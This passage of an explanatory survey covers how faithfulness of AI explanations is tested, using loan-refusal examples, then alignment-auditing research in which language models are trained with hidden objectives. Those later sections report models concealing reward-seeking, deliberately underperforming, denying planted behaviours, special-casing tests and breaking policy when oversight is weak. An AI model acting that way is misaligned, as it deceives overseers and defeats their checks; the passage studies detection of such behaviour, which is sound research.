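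*Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) treats recovering a language model's reward from its behaviour as an open problem, and recommends describing the whole set of rewards that fit instead of choosing one. The lender's auditor could do this. She can infer from her observations that the cost ratio multiplied by the factor by which the model overstates the odds equals four. If the lender let her check its scores against repayments, and she found that they misstated the odds by a factor between 1/1.25 and 1.25, she could divide four by each limit and report that the lender treats a default as between 3.2 and 5 times as costly as losing a good customer.

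## How faithfulness is tested

An auditor who cannot recover a lender's objective can still check whether the lender's stated reasons match what its system does. Most tests of faithfulness change something, usually the applicant's details, and compare the system's response with the one the explanation implies. Like the explanation methods, these tests concern only the rule the system learned.

### Deleting the reasons, or keeping only the reasons

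Suppose a lender's system flags an application if the applicant has missed a payment or has a low income. One applicant has both problems, and the lender tells her that the missed payment was the reason.

In 2020, DeYoung and colleagues introduced two widely used tests for explanations that cite a set of inputs, *R*. Both use the model's score *s* for the output in question, which here is 1 for a flag and 0 for no flag. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write them as

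comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *R*)

sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*R* alone).

Comprehensiveness is how far the score drops when the tester deletes the inputs the explanation cites, and a large drop supports the explanation. Sufficiency is how far the score drops when the tester deletes all the other inputs, and a small drop supports it. For this applicant, deleting a problem means replacing it with a clean payment record or an adequate income.

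| Reasons cited | Score with only those reasons | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without those reasons | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Low income | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Citing only the missed payment scores perfectly on sufficiency and as badly as possible on comprehensiveness. The lender's statement is true if it means that the missed payment was enough to cause a flag, but false if it means that the applicant would have avoided the flag by paying on time. Citing both problems passes both tests. Citing every fact in her application would too, so testers usually limit the number of reasons an explanation can give.

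### Predicting the size of a change

A tester can check the numbers in a feature attribution more directly. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, is the average squared error of the attributions as predictions:

infidelity = average of (φ·*I* − [*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*)])².

Here *I* is a random change to the inputs, φ·*I* is the drop in score that the attributions φ predict for that change, and the square brackets contain the actual drop. Lower values are better.

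In this example, a system flags anyone with at least one of two problems, and the applicant has both. SHAP compares the applicant with someone who has neither problem and attributes 0.5 to each. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the drop in the output that the attributions predict and the actual drop. If the tester removes one problem at a time, the flag stays, so the actual drop is 0 and SHAP's infidelity is 0.5² = 0.25. Attributing zero to both problems would give a perfect infidelity of 0, although it gives no reason for the flag. If the tester removes both problems together, the actual drop is 1, which SHAP predicts correctly and the zero attributions do not. If the tester makes all three changes (removing the first problem, the second, or both) equally often, attributing one third to each problem gives the lowest infidelity. The result depends on which changes the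 tester chooses, and Sarpong and Commey list this as the metric's main limitation.

### Inputs unlike anything in training

The tests so far run the model on altered cases, which may be unlike anything in its training data. A real credit model might receive an application with no income, or one from a 19-year-old with a 30-year credit history. Its score could then change because the application is strange, even if the deleted fact was unimportant.

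Masking inputs can reduce a model's accuracy simply because the model was not trained on masked data. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The tester masks the inputs that an explanation method ranks highest in every training example and trains a new model on the masked data. The tester then compares the new model's accuracy with that of a model trained after masking the same share of inputs at random. If the method has found the important inputs, masking them should reduce accuracy more than random masking does.

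ROAR takes a lot of computation, because the tester must retrain the model for each share of inputs masked. Retraining also means that the results partly reflect what the data contain, not only what the original model learned from them. Suppose the lender's model relies on postcode and ignores the applicant's broadband provider, which carries the same information. Once the tester masks postcode, a retrained model could use the provider and lose no accuracy. The test would then count against an explanation that correctly described the original model.

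### Scrambling the model

An explanation of a trained model ought to change if someone replaces the model's weights with random numbers. Adebayo and colleagues made this a formal test in 2018 and added a second, in which they retrained the model on data with shuffled labels. According to Sarpong and Commey, the best-known result was that guided backpropagation and deconvolution, which draw heat maps over images, failed the random-weights test. Their maps changed too little to explain what the network had learned. Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients passed both tests.

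These sanity checks can disqualify a method, but passing them is weak evidence in its favour. A program that drew a different meaningless heat map for each set of weights would pass the random-weights test.

### Opposite rankings of the same explanations

Shanklin and colleagues proved that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same explanations of the same output in opposite orders. Their proof uses a model with four yes-or-no inputs, which could represent four adverse facts about an applicant, A, B, C and D. With all four present, the score for refusal is 20. Removing only A lowers the score by 12, only B by 3, only C by 2, and only D by 1. With just two facts present, the score is 1 for A and B, 7 for B and C, 6 for C and D, and 5 for A and D.

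The tests compare three sets of attributions. The sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests treat the two facts with the highest attributions as the cited reasons, and the infidelity test removes one fact at a time.

| Attributions to A, B, C, D | Cited reasons | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A and B | 0 | 19 | 14 |
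| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B and C | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C and D | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does best on one test. Attributions of 12, 3, 2 and 1 to facts A, B, C and D exactly predict the effect of removing any single fact, so their infidelity is zero. But removing C and D together lowers the score from 20 to 1. This makes C and D the best pair for comprehensiveness and A and B, the two facts left, the worst pair for sufficiency.

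Adding an adverse fact never lowers the model's score, so the model is not perverse. The calculation is exact, so sampling error does not contribute to the disagreement. The proof shows that such reversals are possible, but not how common they are.

### What a test has to specify

Shanklin and colleagues explain the disagreement by describing each test in three parts:

- The comparisons are the altered inputs on which the tester runs the model.
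- The assessment is the rule for which responses count in the explanation's favour.
- The aggregation is the way the tester combines the results into one number.

Comprehensiveness compares the score once, with the cited inputs deleted, and counts a drop as favourable. Infidelity averages the errors from many comparisons and counts small errors as favourable. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight existing criteria in this form and proved that each version ranks explanations exactly as the original does. Some of the eight check whether attributions match changes in the score, and others check whether the score depends on the cited inputs. The rest check whether the cited inputs are enough to maintain the score on their own, or whether the score stays the same when the other inputs change.

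Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the criteria all check whether a claim about the model's behaviour is true, and that they are neither rival theories of faithfulness nor noisy measurements of one quantity. But an explanation such as "missed payment" could mean either that the missed payment was enough for a flag or that the flag depended on it. Someone has to decide which is meant before anyone can test the explanation, and Shanklin and colleagues argue that this decision should be based on the setting in which people use the explanation.

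### A bank's procedure for choosing reasons

They test this view on a procedure that Nair and colleagues at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed in 2022. The bank later applied for a patent on it. American lenders must give refused applicants the "principal reasons" for the refusal. The procedure groups related inputs into factors, such as credit history, and chooses an approved applicant as a reference. It then uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the two applicants' scores among the factors, and the refusal notice names the factors with the largest shares.

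Shanklin and colleagues show that this is equivalent to choosing the notice that does best on one faithfulness test. The test replaces groups of the applicant's factors with the reference's values and measures how closely the drop in the score follows the share of the named factors that were replaced. They then ask whether the setting justifies the choices built into the test.

They find that it gives fairly clear guidance on the choice of reference. A notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused someone instead of approving her, so the reference should be close to the line between approval and refusal. One of the regulator's examples uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but Nair and colleagues illustrated the procedure with a person at a favourable 75th percentile on every input.

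The setting helps less when factors interact. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 to the log-odds of default, the scale the procedure uses, but neither adds anything alone. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons names delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the figure for credit use were wrong, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it.

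The standard tests also give conflicting results in this case. Deleting delinquency and credit use lowers the log-odds by 7, compared with 5.5 for delinquency and inquiries, so naming credit use scores higher on comprehensiveness. Keeping only delinquency and inquiries preserves 5.5 of the total of 9.5, compared with 3 for delinquency and credit use, so the bank's notice scores higher on sufficiency.

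A lender could instead name the factors that would help the applicant most if corrected one at a time. This fails when either of two problems is enough for a penalty, as with the missed payment and low income. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues leave open how to treat interactions between factors.

### Whether the metrics can be trusted

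Other researchers draw a more pessimistic conclusion from the same disagreements. Shanklin and colleagues quote a 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues that found some metrics "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". They also cite Azzolin and colleagues, who doubt that faithfulness is a sensible design goal for graph neural networks, which process data about linked items. Sarpong and Commey describe an earlier study by Tomsett and colleagues, which found that the method that one metric ranked highest was often ranked lowest by another. It also found that some metrics depended strongly on undocumented settings.

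The proof with four facts weakens part of this criticism. If exact calculations can produce opposite rankings, disagreement between two metrics does not show that either is a bad measure, because each may correctly measure something different.

The criticism about settings is harder to answer. Even after an auditor decides to test whether a refusal depended on income, someone has to choose what to replace the applicant's income with, and that choice can change the result. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that some of these choices may be matters of measurement that the purpose of an explanation does not settle, and their case study resolves only one of the two choices it examines. Their approach therefore clarifies what a test result means but cannot guarantee that the result is stable.

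It also matters who chooses the test. The lender that cited only the missed payment could truthfully report a perfect score for sufficiency. If an auditor chose the claim to test, the replacement values and the method of combining results before seeing any explanations, the lender would have less room to pick a flattering metric.

Some results are encouraging. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) checked explanations across sets of models that were about equally accurate. On Californian house-price data, explanations failed its basic faithfulness check 6% of the time. SHAP's faithfulness averaged about 0.62 on a ranking-based measure, where random attributions would score about 0. But on a harder task, the failure rate reached 26%.

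### When explanation methods disagree

Explanation methods, like the tests, often disagree about the same decision, and the comparison of six methods mentioned earlier found a median rank correlation below 0.5. *GRANITE* (2026) attributes such disagreement mainly to differences in how methods divide the effect of interacting inputs and whether they account for correlations between inputs. It proposes grouping cases into regions where these interactions and correlations are small, so that the methods agree within each region.

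Explanation methods can differ even on whether an input helped or hurt. In *XALIGN* (2026), whose test cases include German credit records, two versions of SHAP and LIME did not always assign the same direction of effect to the same range of an input's values. A lender could therefore tell an applicant that her income counted for her or against her, depending on which explanation software it used.

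The size of an attribution can also depend on how the lender records its data. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared explanations before and after sorting one numerical input into bands, as a lender might with income. The change altered the predicted class in at most 5.8% of cases, but in up to 94% of cases it greatly changed the SHAP values without changing the class. The ranking of the inputs barely changed, so in this test, which covered one dataset and one type of model, the order of the reasons was much more reliable than their sizes. With LIME, rerunning the method changed the ranking more than the banding did.

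Different models can also produce different explanations when the method stays the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applies SHAP to models that make the same predictions, and links the remaining disagreement between their explanations to the type of model. Two differing explanations may both be faithful, because one model may have learned to use postcode and another to use broadband provider. The reason an applicant hears then depends on which of the equally accurate models the lender kept.

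### Explanatory inversion

A further worry is that a method may begin with the model's output and pick out inputs that go with it, instead of tracing how the inputs produced the output. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, call this explanatory inversion and propose a score for it:

inversion score = √([*R*² + (1 − *F*)²]/2).

*R* is a number here, not a set of reasons, and it measures reliance on the output. The tester changes an input and records how closely the change in its attribution correlates with the change in the output. *F* measures faithfulness and is higher when inputs with large attributions have large effects. A score of 0 is best and 1 is worst.

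The formula has a serious flaw, because a faithful method's attributions should often move with the output. Under the rising income rule used earlier, each extra £1,000 raises both the score and the SHAP value by 0.01. The correlation is perfect, so *R* = 1 and the inversion score is at least √(1/2), or about 0.71, even though the explanation is exactly right.

In a second, more informative test in the same paper, Tan and colleagues gave trained models a new feature that tracked the model's output, adding it only at the testing stage. For example, they put a bright pixel in the corner of every image of one class. The models had not learned to use this feature, but several explanation methods gave it importance. That would be an error if a model ignored the pixel completely, but a network might still react to a pixel it never saw in training, and the attribution would then be partly correct.

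Tan and colleagues also proposed a correction that nudges each input without changing the prediction and lowers any attribution that proves unstable. On synthetic data, it reduced inversion by only 1.8% on average.

### SHAP inside a language model

A tester with white-box access can alter a model's internal activity as well as its inputs. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this with GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates the model's internal activity into many features, few of which are active at once. People can often interpret these features.

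Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two classifiers, a linear one and a small neural network, to tell from features inside GPT-2 whether a film review was positive. SHAP and related methods then scored each feature's contribution to the classifier's answer. The researchers checked the scores by strengthening 116 features one at a time inside GPT-2 and measuring how far its next-word prediction shifted between "wonderful" and "awful".

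For the neural classifier, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method agreed fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. But SHAP's correlation with the size of the measured effects was only 0.28 for the neural classifier and 0.26 for the linear one. Its correlations with the direction of those effects, −0.16 and −0.05 respectively, did not differ reliably from zero. Agreement between methods was therefore poor evidence that they had found what drove GPT-2.

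Part of this gap may arise because SHAP explained the classifiers, while the intervention tested GPT-2. A classifier can use information that doesn't affect which word GPT-2 outputs. The linear classifier's weights did predict the direction of the effects, with a correlation of 0.41.

In another experiment, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences to control where the change in sentiment came from. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP scored 0.792 at identifying the features whose activity had changed, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, it scored 0.520, even though GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of cases. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, none of them large enough to detect. Attribution may therefore be better at finding what was present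 than at showing what was missing. These results come from one small model, one layer and one task.

### Whether explanations help people predict a model

Another way to test an explanation is to ask people to use it to predict what the model will do. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions of this test. In forward simulation, people see an input and its explanation and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output, and predict what the model would do if the input changed. An applicant deciding what to improve before she reapplies has to make the second kind of prediction.

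Baer, Zhang and colleagues tested forward simulation with 200 people in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026). They invented an AI that sorted line graphs into two classes, so they knew which part of each graph determined the answer. Each participant saw graphs with highlighting that overlapped that part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 new graphs.

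People who saw highlighting that was 70% or 55% correct made less accurate predictions than those who saw fully correct highlighting. Predictions were no less accurate at 55% than at 70%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Small improvements on a faithfulness metric may therefore make little difference to readers. Even with fully correct highlighting, only some participants predicted well above chance.

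In a study by Baer and colleagues, some people predicted the AI accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it was using. An explanation can therefore meet Zerilli's proposed standard, which is whether it allows people to predict a system's decisions, and still leave them with a false belief about the learned rule. Participants' ratings of their own understanding were also unreliable, since they matched performance only when the explanations were fully correct.

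Earlier experiments gave mixed results, partly because most used pictures that people could interpret without help. Baer and colleagues describe one in which Colin and colleagues found no clear link between the measured correctness of heat maps and how well people could predict the model across several image tasks. In another, Morrison and colleagues gave deliberately wrong explanations to people identifying birds, and accuracy fell, particularly among non-experts.

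Explanations in words have produced larger gains. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants watched an agent and predicted its next action, then read an explanation and predicted again. Their odds of being right were 4 to 18 times as high with the paper's explanations as with two other kinds of explanation or with none. The study found no significant difference between these explanations and ones written by human experts.

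Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested counterfactual simulation on yes-or-no questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. People saw a language model's answer to a question and predicted its answer to an altered version, with and without the model's explanation. The human part of the study covered 50 questions with seven alterations each. The explanations improved predictions by both people and other language models acting as judges. A weaker judge model's accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15, though the gains depended on how Hong and Roth altered the questions.

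Explanations that the model wrote after answering helped the judges slightly more than the reasoning it wrote beforehand. One possible reason is that an explanation reveals information the model treats as true, which helps the judges with related questions even if the model did not use that information to reach its answer.

### Whether explanations help people notice errors

Someone who reviews automated decisions has to judge whether an answer is right. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) points out that this is a different task from predicting what the model will do, and cites several studies in which explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI whether or not it was correct.

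*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) measured how AI assistance affected raters when the AI was wrong. Raters who saw the AI's judgements with its evidence and reasoning did significantly worse than raters with no help. Their odds of choosing the correct label were about 46% of the unassisted odds. At that ratio, a rater who is normally right 70% of the time would be right about 52% of the time. Raters who saw only the AI's overall judgement did not do significantly worse. These figures exclude cases where the AI was right, when following it would help.

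*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes research suggesting why this happens. In one experiment, people treated the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, without evaluating its content. In a neuroradiology study, GPT-4's fluent and detailed reasons encouraged people to defer to it even when its recommendations were wrong. Baer and colleagues also cite studies in which explanations reduced overreliance. But a lender cannot assume that its staff will catch a mistaken refusal just because the software shows them a reason for it.

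## Experiments with planted rules and objectives

Researchers who test whether explanations are faithful usually have no independent record of the rule a model learned. In experiments with planted rules and objectives, they have one because they choose the rule or objective before training the model.

An engineer could invent 100,000 loan applications, refuse every applicant who lives in the south of the city and has been in their job for less than two years, and train a model to copy these decisions. The engineer would then have to test the model on new applications, because it might have learned a different rule that fits the old ones. If the model had learned the planted rule, an explanation of a refusal that listed income first would be wrong, even if it scored well on a faithfulness metric.

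### Planted shortcuts in image models

Early experiments planted spurious signals, details that predict the right answer in the training data but have nothing to do with the task. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In some training sets, they marked one class of image with a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on a signal if adding it moved more than 85% of other images into the marked class, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10%.

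They then scored heat maps by their similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the signal. On this scale, unrelated images score near 0 and identical ones score 1. On hand X-rays with the hospital tag, four attribution methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for networks that relied on the tag. But they also scored between 0.46 and 0.61 for normal networks, which ignored it. An engineer who saw only the maps from a normal network might well have concluded that it relied on the tag. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

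Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Each participant saw heat maps, scores for how much the classifier relied on named concepts, influential training examples, or only its predictions. Participants who did not know about the spurious signals never clearly rejected the classifiers that relied on them, whichever explanation they saw. Among those the researchers had warned, only the group shown concept scores clearly rejected these classifiers. In the same year, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion, that some post-hoc methods may detect a signal nobody named in advance.

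Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, offer a reason for the false alarms. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so it helped predict the animal. In the second it appeared on half of each, and in the third on none. Networks trained on the first version learned to use the watermark. On pictures where it no longer predicted the animal, their score fell from 0.92 to 0.79 (chance is 0.5).

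Five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP, then produced heat maps for all the networks' answers. The presence of a watermark in a test picture accounted for more than 45% of the variation in the importance the methods gave to the watermark's area, while whether the watermark had been a useful clue in training accounted for at most 3%. The heat maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that does not use the network.

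Some of this importance may be justified. A network might have to detect a watermark to ignore it, and networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse when one appeared. But a map that highlights the watermark in all three cases cannot show which network uses it to identify dogs. Clark and colleagues want researchers to re-examine earlier successes, including a well-known 2019 demonstration in which a heat map highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses. That network may have relied on the watermark, but the map would probably have highlighted it even if it had not.

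A newer method that edits the inputs has done better. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) applies it to classifiers that take both an image and a text. The method estimates how much of each decision came from the image, the text and their combination, and flags cases whose mixture is unusual compared with a reference population. It flagged every planted image shortcut and 73.8% of the planted text shortcuts, with no false alarms on inputs without one. It would presumably miss a shortcut that was common in the reference population.

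### Hidden decision rules in language models

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, moved the test to language models. They noticed a flaw in many evaluations of tools that read a model's internal activity. An investigator who has such a tool can usually question the model as well, and if the model's answers reveal the rule, the tool may get credit it does not deserve. Zhong and colleagues therefore controlled how the models explained themselves. Their experiment, released in April 2026, had five steps:

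1. They drew a random decision tree, a set of branching tests that ends in yes or no. Each tree used between one and four of the ten named facts, or fields, that described a case.
2. They trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, on 100,000 examples of the tree's decisions. They kept models that were right on more than 95% of new cases.
3. They trained some models to add a faithful reason after each answer, some to add a misleading reason that cited fields the tree never used, and some to give only the answer.
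4. They showed ten random cases, with the model's answers, to an investigator, which was the language model GPT-5.1. The investigator usually also received the output of one tool for the same ten cases. It then wrote down the rule it inferred.
5. Another language model, GPT-4.1, applied that rule to 90 further cases, and the researchers counted how often the result matched the trained model's answer.

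The cases concerned buying a car, choosing a film, or breaking a safety policy when oversight is weak. In one example, the model breaks the policy if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. A faithful explanation includes those three facts, while a misleading one includes an unauthorised user, a complex request and a low trust score. Zhong and colleagues trained 720 models, 20 for each combination of subject, tree depth and type of explanation.

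They compared several tools:

- Gradients, as before, measure the effect of a small change in each input, here on the balance between yes and no.
- Relevance patching also traces the answer back to the fields, but replaces raw gradients with rules meant to reduce noise.
- The logit lens translates the activity of a middle layer into the words that the model would favour if it stopped there.
- A sparse autoencoder, as in the GPT-2 experiment, supplied features of the model's internal activity, and the investigator saw descriptions of those most relevant to the answer.
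- Circuit tracing maps how such features influence one another on the way from the input to the answer. Anthropic used this approach to study how Claude adds two numbers.

The table shows the percentage of further cases that the investigator predicted correctly, averaged over all tree depths. Each figure has a margin of error of roughly two percentage points.

| What the investigator had besides the ten cases | No explanation | Faithful explanation | Misleading explanation |
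|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Only the investigator in the second row saw the model's explanations. Faithful explanations helped more than any internal tool, but with misleading ones the investigator did slightly worse than with the ten cases alone. Even with faithful explanations, the investigator got almost a fifth of the predictions wrong. It saw only the first ten tokens of each explanation, and each explanation described only the path that one case had taken through the tree. Accurate explanations of ten decisions can therefore omit other branches of the rule, which also limits what a collection of honest refusal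 letters could reveal about a lender.

Where the models gave no explanation or a misleading one, gradients and relevance patching raised accuracy by about 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and the logit lens did not reliably improve it. Zhong and colleagues also tried a simple program that had no access to the model's internals and took a majority vote among decision trees that fitted the ten cases. It scored 77.1% without explanations and 78.5% with misleading ones, about as well as gradients. But the program relied on knowing that the rule was a tree, and an auditor of a real system would not know the form of the rule.

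The task quickly became harder as the tree grew. Nearly every method scored above 90% when the rule used one field. When it used four, the language-model investigators scored between 57% and 61%, little better than always guessing the more common answer, which could score up to 60%.

Relevance patching found the relevant fields much better than these accuracies suggest. On a score that rewards naming the right fields and penalises naming wrong ones, it reached 78.4% for models without explanations, compared with 61.6% for the ten cases alone. But an investigator who knows that risk matters still has to discover that the threshold is 70, and a tree with four fields contains 15 such tests. In this experiment, attribution mostly identified which inputs the rule used and left much of the rule itself unknown.

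To find out why the other tools failed, Zhong and colleagues examined the scores that several of them gave to fields in 80 of the car-buying models. After allowing for which field it was and what value it had, whether the rule used a field accounted for 56% of the variation in scores from relevance patching, 19% for gradients, and about 2% or less for the logit lens and autoencoders. The logit lens's scores depended mainly on which field was being scored. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the logit lens and autoencoders describe how the model represents a case, while gradients follow how it computes the decision. Arghal and colleagues' maze experiment is consistent with this, since their probes located the goal in activity that did not steer the model's moves. Zhong and colleagues did not include circuit tracing in this analysis, so the reason it failed is less certain.

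Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what any internal tool can add. Let *I* be the information that the tool's output carries about the model's next answer, beyond what the observed cases, the explanation and the new case already provide. The best achievable accuracy can then rise by at most

√(*I*/2).

If *I* is 0.02 natural units, the tool can add at most 10 percentage points. If the cases and explanations already reveal the whole rule, *I* is zero and the tool cannot help. Auditors who credit an internal tool therefore have to show what the same investigator could have learned without it.

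There may still be better ways to use these tools. The researchers had a coding agent, Claude Code, spend about 25 hours trying 78 variations on the investigator. The best one beat relevance patching by only one to two points, and the agent found no new source of information inside the models.

### Searching for a hidden objective

A rule about ten labelled fields is far simpler than an objective that could affect any conversation. In 2025, Marks and colleagues planted such an objective by training a language model to seek high scores from reward models and to conceal that it did so. Teams of people who did not know this then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found the objective.

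The successful teams could look inside the model. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) report that these teams inspected the active features of a sparse autoencoder, one of several techniques in the exercise. In a later exercise by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. People with white-box access can therefore sometimes recover a planted objective, but four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate.

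Human teams are scarce and cannot repeat the exercise once they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore gave the same task to an automated agent that could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the objective in 13% of attempts and tended to stick to its early guesses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

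Sheshadri and colleagues then built a larger test. They gave copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, one of 14 hidden behaviours each. These included flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and inventing citations about AI safety. They planted each behaviour by training on either example conversations or documents that described it. They also trained every model, by either a weaker or a stronger method, not to admit its behaviour when asked. These combinations produced 56 models.

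The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned a model, with one extra tool in some runs, and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with conversation alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool, which needed no access to the model's internals, had a second language model write many varied prompts and collected all the responses. When the agent used the same technique but had to write the prompts itself, it did no better than with conversation alone.

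Tools that read or altered a model's internal activity helped only with some models. Across five such tools, the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against disclosure. It hardly changed for models that had learned from conversations. For models with the stronger training, it fell by three to four percentage points.

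Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but they helped with one model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent discovered the scepticism in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with an autoencoder, which showed active features related to AI governance and criticism of government. With each of two black-box tools, the agent discovered it in 15 of 16 runs.

### Evidence that the investigator did not use

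Sheshadri and colleagues found that an investigating agent often failed to guess correctly even when its tools produced useful evidence, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. One of their models responded to impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only on the given test cases. A sparse autoencoder picked out features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, which was close to the answer. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and never checked for this kind of cheating.

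In another case, a model became steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries from an automated testing program described this directly, but the agent mistook it for a tendency to agree with the user. In two-thirds of the runs that offered one of the simpler black-box tools, the agent never used it.

Some tools worsened the agent's performance. One shifted the models' activity in a direction associated with honesty, and the models then often reported faults they did not have. The agent pursued these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

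Sheshadri and colleagues point out that checking a hypothesis is easier than thinking of the right one. The people in Adebayo and colleagues' study also had difficulty thinking of the right hypothesis when nobody had told them about the planted signals. A more capable investigator might think of better hypotheses, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap may narrow as agents improve. Until then, demonstrating that a tool's output contains the answer does not show that an auditor would find it.

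The success criterion was also lenient, since the agent had ten guesses and needed only to describe a behaviour. An agent that guessed "favours Russia in policy discussions" would succeed without learning whether the model represented this as a goal or had only learned to produce such answers. These results are therefore better evidence about recovering part of the learned rule than about recovering a represented goal.

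### A shared catalogue of features

An autoencoder trained on one model produces thousands of features, and most of them would appear in any language model. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, try to remove the common ones first. They train a single catalogue, or atlas, of 65,536 features on four language models together. To audit a fifth model, they reconstruct as much of its internal activity as they can from the atlas, and train a second autoencoder on the remainder:

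remainder = the model's activity − the atlas's reconstruction of it.

Anything peculiar to the new model should appear in this remainder, without the common features competing for attention.

Wu and Che tested the method by planting three objectives in versions of the models Mistral and Qwen: promoting an imaginary dessert called Lunaria Mousse, arguing for Ptolemy's theory that planets move in epicycles, and inserting praise of the Flying Spaghetti Monster. A feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs, three for each base model. For Mistral, the best matching feature ranked twelfth with an ordinary sparse autoencoder and ninth with a crosscoder, which learns one set of features from two models. Wu and Che did not train these two alternatives for Qwen.

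Wu and Che also suppressed the six most relevant directions in the remainder while the models were writing, and the rate at which the models expressed the planted objectives fell from 100% to zero. This is stronger evidence than a ranking because it shows that activity along those directions influenced what the models wrote. It does not show that the suppression removed only the objective, and Wu and Che acknowledge that such interventions can make answers generic.

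The main weakness is how they ranked the features. They compared transcripts in which the models expressed the objective with transcripts in which the models did not, so the auditor already had prompts that brought it out. Anyone reading the first set would have noticed the recommendations for Lunaria Mousse. The experiment therefore shows that the atlas can locate a known behaviour inside a model, which is easier than the task Marks and colleagues set their teams. The atlas would also treat any aim shared by all the reference models as normal.

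### How realistic planted cases are

Nobody planted the hypothetical lender's postcode rule, and a language model could likewise acquire an unwanted aim from ordinary training. Researchers disagree about how much they can learn about such an aim from experiments with planted rules and objectives.

Planted aims can be unrealistically easy to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) took 33 models with planted facts, habits or preferences and compared each with its original version. They gave both versions ordinary web text unrelated to the planted subject and averaged the difference in their activity over the first few tokens. When they translated this difference into words, the words were often about the planted subject. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, one of the top words was "Culinary".

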